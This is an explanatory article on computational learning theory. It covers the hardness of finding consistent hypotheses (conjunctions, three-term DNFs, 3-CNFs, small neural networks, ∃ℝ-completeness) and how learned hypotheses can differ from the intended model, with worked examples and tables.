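# Computational hardness of finding a consistent hypothesis and its bearing on learned AI goals

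## What it means to find a hypothesis and to check one

Computational learning theory is the part of computer science that studies how much data and computing time a machine needs to learn a rule from examples. Testing a rule against a set of examples is usually fast, since it only requires running the rule on each example and comparing the answers. Finding a rule that passes the test can take far longer, and for some kinds of rule no known method finishes in a reasonable time. This gap matters for artificial intelligence because developers do not write the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. They choose a training procedure that searches an enormous space of possible systems for one that scores well on the training data, and the system they get depends on where that search ends.

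A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that maps inputs to outputs. It may be a formula, a program, or a set of values for the weights of a neural network (the adjustable numbers inside it). The *hypothesis class* is the set of hypotheses a learning algorithm may output. A hypothesis is *consistent* if it gives the right output on every training example. The *consistency problem* is to take training examples and a hypothesis class, and either find a consistent hypothesis in the class or report that there is none. *COS 511*, Princeton University's course on the theory of machine learning, treats learnability as a property of classes rather than of a single rule, since a programmer who knew the rule in advance could write it into the algorithm.

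### A class in which finding is easy

Boolean conjunctions are a good first example. Each input is a string of n bits, and each bit records a yes-or-no attribute, such as whether an object is red. A *literal* is a variable, such as x₂ (true when the second bit is 1), or its negation, ¬x₂ (true when the second bit is 0). A conjunction joins literals with AND, so x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ outputs 1 on exactly the inputs whose second bit is 1 and third bit is 0. Each variable can appear as is, appear negated or be left out, so there are 3ⁿ conjunctions over n variables.

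Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave a fast method for learning a family of formulas, the simplest of which are conjunctions. In the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, Servedio (2025) calls the version for conjunctions the elimination algorithm. The algorithm starts with the conjunction of all 2n literals, which no input satisfies because it contains both x₁ and ¬x₁. For each positive example (labeled 1), it deletes every literal that is false on that example. After going through all the positive examples, it checks that the remaining conjunction rejects all the negative ones.

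Schapire and Chen (2018), in *COS 511*, work a case with five examples over five bits. They use plain variables only, but a run that starts from all ten literals ends at the same answer:

| Example | Label | Step | Hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | + | delete x₁, ¬x₂, ¬x₃, x₄, ¬x₅ | ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ ¬x₄ ∧ x₅ |
| 11011 | + | delete ¬x₁, x₃, ¬x₄ | x₂ ∧ x₅ |
| 11001 | + | delete nothing | x₂ ∧ x₅ |
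| 00101 | − | confirm output 0 (x₂ is false) | x₂ ∧ x₅ |
| 11000 | − | confirm output 0 (x₅ is false) | x₂ ∧ x₅ |

If any consistent conjunction exists, this procedure finds one. A consistent conjunction outputs 1 on every positive example, so all of its literals are true there and the algorithm deletes none of them. The final hypothesis therefore contains every literal of every consistent conjunction, and it rejects whatever any of them rejects. If it accepts a negative example, no conjunction is consistent with the examples. This would happen if the input 01001 were added to the five examples with a negative label, because x₂ ∧ x₅ accepts it. The running time is O(mn), according to lecture notes from Washington University in St. Louis, which means at most a constant times mn, where m is the number of examples and n is the number of variables.

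### Easy to solve and easy to check

An algorithm is *polynomial-time* if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of its input. The elimination algorithm is polynomial-time, but trying all 3ⁿ conjunctions one by one is not. With 100 variables there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ conjunctions, and a machine that tested a billion a second would need more than 10³¹ years to try them all.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* gives the example of a party guest who wants to know whether they recognize anyone in the room. If the host suggests that the guest knows Rose and says where she is, the guest can confirm it with a glance. Without the suggestion, the guest has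 to search the whole room. The question "does any hypothesis in this class fit these examples?" is in NP whenever the hypotheses are short and quick to run, because a hypothesis that fits is the proof.

Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is an open question, and most researchers expect that the answer is no. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, many of them regard the conjecture that P is strictly smaller than NP as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. The proof that Anthropic published in 2026, which NDTV covered in *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, concerns a related algebraic question and does not settle P versus NP. Software has checked the proof but, by Anthropic's own account, no human mathematician has.

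RP is a class of yes-or-no problems that lies between P and NP. Each problem in RP has an algorithm that can make random choices, runs in polynomial time, never answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and answers "yes" at least half the time when that is correct. Running the algorithm twenty times reduces the chance of missing a "yes" to below one in a million, so RP problems are easy for practical purposes. Because learning algorithms work from random examples, theorems about the hardness of learning often assume that RP differs from NP, which is a stronger assumption than that P differs from NP.

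A *reduction* translates one problem into another so that solving the second solves the first. Schapire and Chen give a simple example. Suppose a program can only find conjunctions without negations. We can extend it to handle negations by appending to each example a flipped copy of itself, so that 1101 becomes 11010010. A plain variable in the second half is then equivalent to a negated variable in the first. This reduction extends a fast method to a new problem, but theorists also use reductions to prove that problems are hard. If a problem that everyone believes to be hard translates quickly into problem B, then a fast method for B would solve the hard problem quickly too. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A reduction from graph colouring shows that the consistency problem is NP-hard for a class only slightly richer than conjunctions.

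NP-hardness is a *worst-case* notion. If a problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance unless P equals NP, but an algorithm may still solve nearly all the instances that arise in practice. *Average-case* hardness is the stronger property that no efficient algorithm solves typical instances drawn from some stated distribution. Ciphers need average-case hardness because they must resist attack for typical keys, not just a few. The distinction matters for training real systems, because a proof that the consistency problem is NP-hard for some class of networks does not show that training will fail on the data developers actually have.

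### From fitting the examples to learning

A learner can find a consistent hypothesis without learning anything. Schapire and Chen observe that if the class allows an OR of any number of conjunctions, the learner can write one conjunction for each positive example, true only on that example, and OR them together. The result fits the examples perfectly because it copies them.

Valiant's answer was to require success on new examples, and his definition, slightly revised, is now the standard one of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. An unknown distribution D produces inputs, and an unknown target rule f from a known class labels them. The error of a hypothesis h is the probability that h and f disagree on a fresh input from D. For every f in the class, every D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, a PAC learner for the class must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis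 with error at most ε. The learner must be allowed some error, ε, because an input that turns up once in a billion draws will probably be missing from the sample, and some chance of failure, δ, because any sample can be very unrepresentative.

A *proper* learner must output a hypothesis from the same class as the target. An *improper* learner (Servedio writes "non-proper") may output a hypothesis in any form, provided that it is quick to run. Otherwise, a learner could output the training data with an instruction to do the search later, which would only postpone the hard computation. According to Servedio's survey, hardness results for learners that must use a particular form of hypothesis rest on worst-case assumptions such as P ≠ NP, while results that apply to every efficient learner, whatever form its hypotheses take, rest on average-case assumptions from cryptography.

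An efficient proper PAC learner gives a randomised algorithm for the consistency problem. Given m training examples, let D pick each with probability 1/m, and run the learner with the target error set below 1/m. A hypothesis with error below 1/m must be right on every example, since a single mistake would give an error of at least 1/m. The algorithm tests the learner's output on the examples and answers "yes" only if it fits them all. This is an RP algorithm, so if the consistency problem for the class is NP-hard, an efficient proper learner would imply RP = NP.

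### How many examples suffice

In the other direction, from consistency to learning, there is a simple bound for any finite hypothesis class H. Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis gives the right answer on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and on m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses. The probability that at least one of them fits all m examples is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

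m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, every consistent hypothesis in H has error at most ε, except with probability δ. This holds however the learner picks among them. Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *COS 511*, interpret ln|H| as a description length because, in base 2, the logarithm is the number of bits needed to give each hypothesis a unique name.

For conjunctions over 100 variables, |H| is 3¹⁰⁰ and ln|H| is about 109.9. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 10 × (109.9 + 3.0), or 1,129 examples. The Washington University notes use a cruder, literal-by-literal argument that gives about 8,300 at the same settings. If H instead contained every Boolean function of 100 variables, the bound would exceed the number of possible inputs, so the low figure for conjunctions depends on restricting H to a small class.

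The bound does not account for computation time. It holds equally for the elimination algorithm, which needs a few hundred thousand elementary steps on those 1,129 examples, and for the exhaustive search, which would outlast the universe. Servedio makes the same point with a much richer class, all Boolean circuits of polynomial size. A polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any of them, but only with an efficient way to find a circuit that fits the examples is this useful, and consistent hypotheses "may be hard to come by".

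### Gradient descent, inductive bias and the intended model

Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*. The weights w start at random values. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples, and calculus gives the direction in which a small change to the weights lowers L fastest. Each step moves the weights slightly in that direction, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the size of the step. Training often takes millions of steps. *Stochastic* gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation. Unlike the elimination algorithm, gradient descent cannot establish that no consistent hypothesis exists. If the loss stops falling above zero, the class may contain no consistent hypothesis, or it may contain one that gradient descent did not reach.

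*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a training method prefer one consistent hypothesis to another. Without the last of the five examples above, 11000, two conjunctions fit the remaining four, x₂ and x₂ ∧ x₅. The elimination algorithm returns the longer one because it deletes a literal only when a positive example makes that literal false. As Valiant noted of his own method, such a hypothesis can err only by classifying a positive input as negative. The choice of hypothesis class is also a bias. Exactly one conjunction fits all five examples, but about 134 million Boolean functions on five bits do, since the examples leave 27 of the 32 inputs free. The inductive bias of gradient descent comes from the network's architecture, the starting weights and the details of the steps, and it is much harder to write down.

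The *intended model* is the one that behaves as its designers want on all inputs that matter, including those absent from training. Suppose the designers of the four-example system wanted x₂. This model is in the class and fits the data, but the algorithm returns x₂ ∧ x₅ instead, and would do so even on a faster computer. Adding the example 11000 with a positive label would rule out x₂ ∧ x₅, but the designers would have to know to include it.

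### Three kinds of checking

Checking a hypothesis can mean testing whether it fits the training set. This takes one run of the hypothesis on each of the m training examples, and it is the sense in which the consistency problem is easy to check.

Checking a hypothesis can also mean estimating its error on new examples from the same distribution. This too takes little computation, given fresh data. A hypothesis that errs on one input in a hundred will pass 300 random tests without an error only about 5% of the time. A good fit to the training set can't replace this test. In a classroom exercise that Schapire and Cofer describe, students guessed the binary labels of the numbers 1 to 30. The best set of guesses had an error of 20% on the ten training numbers and 40% on the next ten. The labels had come from coin flips, so the expected error of every set of guesses on new numbers was 50%, and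 the best one fit the training data only by luck.

The most demanding kind of check establishes that a hypothesis behaves well on every input. Random tests cannot do this, because an input that is rare in testing may be common in use. Servedio compares the PAC learner to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Trying every input is not feasible either, since 100 bits give about 10³⁰ of them. If the hypothesis is a conjunction, anyone who knows the intended conjunction can compare the two lists of literals instead. For a neural network, a check of this kind can itself be a hard computational problem, and often nobody has a written specification to check against.

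Any learning problem therefore raises three questions: whether the class contains a consistent hypothesis, whether the algorithm can find one, and whether the one it finds is the intended model. For conjunctions, a single quick run of the elimination algorithm settles the first two. It cannot determine whether the designers wanted x₂ or x₂ ∧ x₅, and with only the four examples, neither could an algorithm with unlimited time.

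## Three-term formulas: hard to find in one form, easy in another

The elimination algorithm finds a consistent conjunction quickly whenever one exists. If we allow an OR of up to three conjunctions, the consistency problem becomes NP-hard. Such a formula is called a *three-term DNF* (short for disjunctive normal form), and each of its conjunctions is a *term*. For example, (x₁ ∧ x₄) ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ x₅ outputs 1 when at least one of its three terms is true. Pitt and Valiant (1988) proved the hardness in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* by a reduction from colouring problems. They also showed that a fast algorithm can learn these functions if it may write its answer in a different form.

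### Turning a graph into examples

A graph consists of vertices and edges, each of which joins two vertices. A 3-colouring gives every vertex one of three colours, and it is legal if no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Checking whether a colouring is legal only requires looking at each edge once. Finding a legal colouring is harder, because a graph with 100 vertices has 3¹⁰⁰ possible colourings, and deciding whether a graph has a legal one is NP-hard.

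The reduction turns a graph with n vertices into a set of n-bit examples. Each vertex i becomes a positive example with a 0 in position i and 1s everywhere else. Each edge between i and j becomes a negative example with 0s in positions i and j and 1s everywhere else. A three-term DNF fits all these examples exactly when the graph has a legal 3-colouring.

The simplest case is a triangle, which has three vertices and an edge between each pair. Suppose vertex 1 is red, vertex 2 is green and vertex 3 is blue. Each colour gives the conjunction of all the variables whose vertices have a different colour. Red gives x₂ ∧ x₃, green gives x₁ ∧ x₃ and blue gives x₁ ∧ x₂.

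| Comes from | Example | Label | x₂ ∧ x₃ | x₁ ∧ x₃ | x₁ ∧ x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vertex 1 | 011 | + | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| vertex 2 | 101 | + | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| vertex 3 | 110 | + | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| edge 1–2 | 001 | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| edge 1–3 | 010 | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| edge 2–3 | 100 | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The OR of the three terms classifies all six examples correctly. The same construction works for any legal colouring of any graph. The positive example for vertex i makes only xᵢ false, and the term for the colour of i leaves xᵢ out, so that term is true. The negative example for an edge makes the variables for its two endpoints false. The endpoints have different colours, so every term contains at least one of those variables and is false.

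The complete graph on four vertices, in which every pair of vertices shares an edge, has no legal 3-colouring because two of the four vertices must have the same colour. The positive examples are 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, and the negative examples are the six strings with two 0s. If a three-term DNF accepted all four positives, one term would have to accept two of them, say 0111 and 1011. These strings differ in their first two bits, so a literal on x₁ or x₂ would make the term reject one of them. The term must therefore ignore those bits, so it also accepts 0011. But 0011 is the negative example for the edge between vertices 1 and 2, so no three-term DNF fits the examples.

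We can also use this argument to get a colouring from a formula. Given a three-term DNF consistent with a graph's examples, we number its terms and colour each vertex with the number of the first term that accepts its positive example. If two vertices with the same colour shared an edge, their common term would accept the negative example for that edge, which consistency rules out. A fast method for the consistency problem would therefore give a fast method for three-colouring graphs.

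A reduction from graph colouring cannot prove hardness for two terms, because it is easy to tell whether a graph can be coloured with two colours. Pitt and Valiant handled that case with a more general problem, in which a constraint may cover any number of vertices and requires only that they do not all have the same colour. This problem is NP-hard even with two colours, so the consistency problem is hard for every fixed number of terms of two or more.

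### Why a proper learner would have to colour graphs

A proper PAC learner may have error up to ε, but if the distribution is uniform over m examples and ε is just below 1/m, it has to fit every example. The complete graph on four vertices gives ten examples, so ε = 0.09 is small enough. The running time stays polynomial because 1/ε is only slightly more than m. When the examples come from a graph, a formula that fits them gives a legal 3-colouring of the graph, so an efficient proper PAC learner for three-term DNFs would imply RP = NP.

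The distribution in this proof includes only examples built from a graph. Pitt and Valiant state that their proofs show infeasibility only for particular distributions, and that more natural ones might be easier. The uniform distribution over all n-bit inputs is easier. As Servedio explains, a term with t literals is true on a uniformly random input with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so a learner can ignore long terms and add almost no error. The formulas that come from colourings have long terms, since each variable appears in two of the three. With 99 vertices divided equally among the colours, every term has 66 literals and would almost never be true on a uniformly random input. Under the proof's distribution, however, each term accepts a third of the positive examples, which the other two terms reject.

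### Allowing more terms

Learning k-term DNFs can remain hard even when the learner may use a few more terms than the target has. Pitt and Valiant showed that, for every k of at least 4, no efficient algorithm learns k-term DNFs by outputting formulas with up to 2k − 3 terms, unless RP = NP. For example, a ten-term target is still hard to learn if the learner's formula may have 17 terms. This is because extra terms correspond to extra colours in a graph-colouring problem, and colouring a graph with slightly more colours than it needs is also NP-hard.

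Later work on approximate colouring made the result much stronger. In *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes*, Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues (2007) showed that two-term DNFs are hard to learn with k-term DNFs for any constant k. They combined Pitt and Valiant's reduction with a theorem about colouring vertices so that no specified group of three is all one colour. Finding such a colouring with any fixed number of colours is NP-hard, even if two colours are enough. They also showed that, unless RP = NP, no efficient learner for DNFs with no fixed limit on the number of terms can answer with a DNF, even one larger than the target by any polynomial factor.

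Other kinds of hypothesis are also hard to find. A *halfspace* is a rule that compares a weighted sum of the input bits with a threshold. *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (Ghoshal and Saket, 2019) proves that it is NP-hard to learn a two-term DNF with any function of a constant number of halfspaces. This holds even for *weak* learning, where the hypothesis only has to do slightly better than guessing. A learner with a two-term target can therefore fail with many kinds of hypothesis, including some much more expressive than the target class.

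### The same function as a 3-CNF

All of these results depend on restricting what the learner may output, and a different output format avoids them. A *clause* is an OR of literals, and a *3-CNF* (conjunctive normal form) is an AND of any number of clauses with at most three literals each. Every three-term DNF is equivalent to a 3-CNF. This 3-CNF contains every clause that can be formed by taking one literal from each of the three terms.

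To see that the two formulas agree, suppose first that some term is true on an input. All of its literals are then true, and every clause contains one of them, so every clause is true. If instead all three terms are false, each has at least one false literal, and the clause that picks those three literals is false. For the triangle, the rewriting gives eight clauses. After removing repetitions and clauses that follow from shorter ones, we get

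(x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂) = (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃).

Both sides are true when at least two of the three bits are 1.

A 3-CNF is a conjunction of clauses, so the elimination algorithm can learn it by treating each clause as a single variable. It starts with the AND of every possible clause of up to three literals and deletes each clause that is false on some positive example. The result is consistent for the same reason as with plain conjunctions. There are at most (2n)³ such clauses, so this takes polynomial time. Pitt and Valiant credit the observation to Boppana, and the method itself is Valiant's, from 1984.

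The algorithm can easily find a consistent 3-CNF even when the examples encode an NP-hard problem, partly because finding one doesn't show whether the graph has a legal 3-colouring. A consistent 3-CNF exists for every graph. One such formula has a clause xᵢ ∨ xⱼ for each edge between i and j, with the clauses joined by AND. A positive example has a single 0, so it makes every clause true, while the negative example for an edge makes that edge's clause false. For the complete graph on four vertices, this gives six clauses that fit all ten examples, although no three-term DNF does.

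Enlarging a class can therefore make it easier to learn. Three-term DNFs are hard to learn properly, but the union of three-term DNFs and 3-CNFs is not, because the learner can always answer with a 3-CNF. Pitt and Valiant point out that adding targets makes learning harder, since the learner must handle more possible rules, while adding hypotheses makes it easier, since more answers count as correct. Their theorem rules out an efficient way to produce a good three-term DNF, but a 3-CNF learner can still predict the underlying function efficiently.

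The form can still matter to the people who use the result. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) uses this example to show that insisting on a readable hypothesis can make a feasible learning problem infeasible. Suppose the target has three terms of five literals each, all on different variables. It has 15 literals and fits on one line as a DNF, but the equivalent 3-CNF has 125 clauses and 375 literals. The learner's output will also contain any wrong clauses that the examples have not eliminated. Comparing the hypothesis with the intended rule by reading it would be much harder with the 3-CNF, even if the two formulas agreed on every input.

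### The price in data

The larger class also has a weaker guarantee for the same amount of data. The bound for finite classes, m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)), makes it possible to compare the two at n = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| | Three-term DNF | 3-CNF |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses, at most | 3³⁰⁰ | 2¹³¹³⁶⁰⁰ |
| ln\|H\| | about 330 | about 910,500 |
| Examples that suffice | about 3,300 | about 9.1 million |
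| Known polynomial-time method | none | elimination |

The exponent 1,313,600 is the number of clauses on one, two or three different variables out of 100. With 9.1 million examples, elimination needs at most about 1.2 × 10¹³ clause checks, which would take between three and four hours at a billion checks per second. Trying every three-term DNF would need only 3,300 examples, but there are about 10¹⁴³ formulas to try.

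Both sample sizes are upper bounds, so fewer examples may be enough. The bound for 3-CNFs covers every 3-CNF target, but here the target is always one of the few that come from a three-term DNF. According to Servedio, a learner for arbitrary k-CNFs must use a number of examples that grows as n to a power proportional to k, but the proof does not apply to k-term DNFs. A learner for k-term DNFs that runs in time polynomial in both n and k is therefore still conceivable. Nobody has found one in four decades, and for constant k the best known running time is still the n^O(k) of Valiant's method.

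That running time limits the rewriting to formulas with few terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that trading data for time remains efficient as long as k, the number of terms, is constant. With ten terms over 100 variables, there are more than 10¹⁶ clauses to consider. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) reports that, under average-case assumptions, learning DNFs is hard if the number of terms grows with n, whatever form the answer takes.

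For some other classes, fast learning provably requires more data. *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (2013) studies halfspaces on inputs with at most three non-zero entries. About n/ε² examples are enough for a learner with unlimited time, and about n²/ε² for an efficient one. Under an average-case hardness assumption, no efficient learner can succeed with close to n/ε² examples.

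*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) contains the first proof of such a trade-off from a worst-case assumption. The class is built from *satisfiability*, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a Boolean formula true. Each rule belongs to one formula φ. An input consists of a formula and a position i. If the input formula is φ, the rule outputs the i-th bit of an encoded solution to φ, and otherwise it outputs 0. (If φ has no solution, a string of zeros is encoded instead.) The encoding is an error-correcting code, so the whole solution can be recovered from most of the encoded bits.

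A learner with unlimited time needs very few examples, and the number depends on ε but not on n. A single example labeled 1 reveals φ, and the learner can then solve φ by exhaustive search and predict everything else. A learner with on the order of n examples does not have to solve φ, because the labels contain nearly all of the encoded solution and the learner can decode the rest.

If a fast learner could learn the class from only a few examples, say s, we could use it to solve satisfiability. Given a formula φ, we choose s random positions, try all 2ˢ labelings of them, and run the learner on each. If φ is satisfiable, one labeling is correct, and from it the learner will probably produce a hypothesis that decodes to a solution, which is quick to check. When s is about log n, there are only polynomially many labelings, so a polynomial-time learner would imply RP = NP. Under the stronger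 assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, there is a constant c such that any learner with at most cn examples needs exponential time. Increasing the data by a constant factor then reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial.

Unlike Pitt and Valiant's theorem, this result applies to improper learners, so changing the form of the hypothesis does not help, although collecting more examples does. Blanc and colleagues designed the class for the proof, and they leave open whether their technique extends to classes that researchers already suspected of having this trade-off, such as decision lists (chains of if-then-else rules). It remains unknown whether an efficient learner for three-term DNFs needs more than a few thousand examples at n = 100.

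## The three-node neural network, and why larger networks are easier to fit

A neural network's architecture (which nodes connect to which, and what function each node computes) determines its hypothesis class. Each setting of the weights is one hypothesis, so fitting a network to data is a consistency problem. In 1987 Stephen Judd showed that this problem is NP-hard for networks with irregular wiring and a number of hidden nodes that grows with the number of inputs. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) proved the same for a regular network with only two hidden nodes.

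### Splitting sets with two hidden nodes

The network takes n input bits. Two hidden nodes, N₁ and N₂, each receive all the bits, and an output node, N₃, receives the outputs of N₁ and N₂. Every node computes a halfspace: it outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above its threshold and −1 otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds fit a given list of examples.

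The reduction starts from *set splitting*, the NP-hard problem of dividing a set of elements into two groups so that no subset on a given list lies entirely inside one group. Pitt and Valiant used the same problem for two-term formulas, with colours in place of groups.

Suppose for now that N₃ must compute AND, so that the network accepts an input only if both hidden nodes do. The all-zeros string is a positive example. Each element i becomes a negative example with a single 1 in position i. Each listed subset becomes a positive example with 1s in the positions of its elements.

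With three elements and the subsets {1,2} and {2,3}, putting 2 in one group and 1 and 3 in the other splits both subsets. This split determines the weights. N₁ has weight −1 for each element of the first group and weight n for the others, N₂ has the reverse, and both have the threshold −½. Here n = 3, so the weighted sums are 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ for N₁ and −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ for N₂.

| Comes from | Example | Label | N₁'s sum | N₂'s sum | N₁ AND N₂ |
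|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| origin | 000 | + | 0 | 0 | + |
| element 1 | 100 | − | 3 | −1 | − |
| element 2 | 010 | − | −1 | 3 | − |
| element 3 | 001 | − | 3 | −1 | − |
| {1,2} | 110 | + | 2 | 2 | + |
| {2,3} | 011 | + | 2 | 2 | + |

The recipe works for any split. The node for an element's own group rejects that element's example. For each group, a listed subset has at least one element outside it, and that element's weight of n outweighs any −1s from the rest of the subset, so both nodes accept the subset's example.

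Adding the subset {1,3} makes a split impossible, because two of the three elements must share a group and every pair is now on the list. It also adds the positive example 101, and no weights fit the resulting seven examples. Each of the three negative examples needs a hidden node that rejects it, and there are only two hidden nodes, so one node rejects two of them, say 100 and 001. Its weights w₁ and w₃ are then both at most its threshold θ. The same node accepts 000, where its sum is 0, so θ is negative. Then w₁ + w₃ ≤ 2θ < θ, so the node wrongly rejects 101. By the same argument, working weights give a split for any list of subsets if each element goes in the group of a node that rejects its example.

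An unrestricted N₃ could compute something other than AND, such as OR. Blum and Rivest exclude the alternatives by adding three input bits, which are 0 in all the old examples, and six new examples, which are 0 on all the old bits. On the new bits, 101 and 011 are positive, while 100, 010, 001 and 111 are negative. The all-zeros string is also positive, which makes three positives. Any two of them have the same midpoint as some two of the negatives (000 and 101, for instance, share theirs with 100 and 001), so a halfspace that contains two positives must also contain a negative. This rules out a single halfspace. It also rules out an OR of two halfspaces, since one of them would have to contain at least two of the positives and no negatives. Only AND remains, apart from swapping which side of a hidden node counts as accepting. If the original set has a split, the weights 1, 1, −1 for N₁ and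 −1, −1, 1 for N₂ on the new bits fit the new examples too.

Changing the representation can help, as it did with three-term formulas. If the output node computes XOR, the network's answer depends on the sign of the product of two weighted sums. Blum and Rivest note that a single threshold node can then classify the same examples if its inputs include the product of every pair of original inputs.

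Fitting a single threshold node is easy. Each example gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights, w·x ≥ θ + 1 for a positive example and w·x ≤ θ − 1 for a negative one (scaling up any working weights provides the margin). Linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time or shows that none exists. The six examples in the table have no solution, because 000 and 110 have the same midpoint as 100 and 010. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) note in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions* that a network with any fixed number of hidden threshold nodes is also easy to fit if the number of inputs is fixed. A plane can divide m points in d dimensions in only about mᵈ ways, so an algorithm can try them all when d is small, and the three-node network is hard to fit only when it has many inputs.

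### Continuous activations and real-valued weights

Gradient descent cannot train threshold nodes directly, because a small change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged. Practical networks use continuous *activation functions*, which turn a node's weighted sum into its output. Blum and Rivest conjectured that their result would also hold for the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth version of the threshold.

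DasGupta and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network can fit its data is NP-complete when the network has two hidden nodes whose activation rises in a straight line between two constant levels. They left the question open for the sigmoid, and explained why no hardness theorem could cover every function of that general shape. Mathematicians have constructed contrived but smooth and bounded activation functions that let a small network fit any data, so the answer is always yes and the problem is trivial.

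Most later work concerns the *ReLU*, max(0, x), which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Finding the lowest-error weights is NP-hard even for a single ReLU node. But if some weights fit the data exactly, linear programming can find them, because each label gives a linear equation or inequality.

With real-valued weights, fitting may be harder than any problem in NP. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, placed the problem in a class called the *existential theory of the reals*, or ∃ℝ. The defining problem of this class is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. For example, the system x² + y² ≤ 1 and y² ≥ 2x² − 1 has the solution x = y = 0. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger. Every problem in ∃ℝ can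 be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

The difference is in how answers are checked. A "yes" answer in NP has a short proof, but a solution in real numbers may be too long to write down. The equation x² = 2 has no solution with finitely many digits. The system x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on has a whole-number solution, but x₁₀₀ has more than 10²⁹ digits. If exact weights can also be too long to write down, we can no longer assume that a proposed fit is easy to check, unless the checker can do each arithmetic operation on real numbers in a single step.

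Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that network training is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning that it is in the class ∃ℝ and at least as hard as every other problem in it. Their proof uses identity activations and a pattern of connections chosen to make training difficult. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) pointed out that those instances would be easy if the network had all possible connections between layers, and proved completeness for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs.

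The reduction encodes equations of the forms X + Y = Z and X·Y = 1, which are enough to express every problem in ∃ℝ. Each hidden ReLU node computes a function over the input plane that is flat on one side of a line and sloped on the other. Data points can fix the sum of several such functions everywhere except for the slope of one strip, and this slope represents a variable. Where strips cross, their contributions add up, so the label of a data point placed there imposes a linear equation on the variables. Encoding X·Y = 1 requires the second output. Both outputs bend along the same lines because they share the hidden nodes, and this relates a slope in one output nonlinearly to a slope in the other. With a single output, the problem is only NP-complete.

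The reduction also shows that some sets of whole-number data can be fit exactly only with irrational weights. For activations such as the sigmoid, exact training might not even be decidable, according to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such results. In that case, no algorithm could settle every instance, however long it ran.

These theorems are about exact optima, which developers do not need. Abrahamsen and colleagues observe that practical training uses 32-bit or even 8-bit numbers, and they did not know whether getting within a small ε of the best possible error is also hard. They call ∃ℝ-completeness an indication of practical difficulty, but not conclusive evidence of it.

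### More hidden nodes than examples

All of these reductions need a network that is small compared with its training set. Bertschinger and colleagues note that a network with more hidden nodes than data points can fit the data exactly, as long as no input appears with two different labels. Their own hard instances therefore need at least about as many examples as hidden nodes.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives a short construction that also finds the weights quickly. Given n examples with d inputs each, the construction uses a direction a for which a·x is different for every example, and sorts the examples by this value. Each example gets its own ReLU node, which switches on at a point bⱼ just below that example's value and above the previous one. The network's output is Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0). Only the first node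 is active on the first example, so that example's label determines w₁. Only the first two nodes are active on the second example, so its label then determines w₂, and so on. The network has 2n + d weights, and finding them takes no search.

The seven examples that the three-node network could not fit show how this works. With a = (1, 2, 4), the inputs 000, 100, 010, 110, 001, 101 and 011 get the values 0 to 6 in that order, and their labels are +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1 and +1. If each node switches on half a unit below its example, solving for one weight at a time gives the weights 2, −8, 12, −8, 0, 8 and −12. This network fits all seven examples, but the subsets they encode still have no split. As with the 3-CNF, fitting the examples with the larger class does not solve the hard problem they encode.

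Nothing in the construction ensures that the network is right on inputs outside the examples. On 111, the only input missing from the examples, this network outputs −5. If we reverse the direction to (−1, −2, −4) and let the first node switch on at −8, we get another network that fits all seven examples but outputs +½ on 111.

### Gradient descent on random labels

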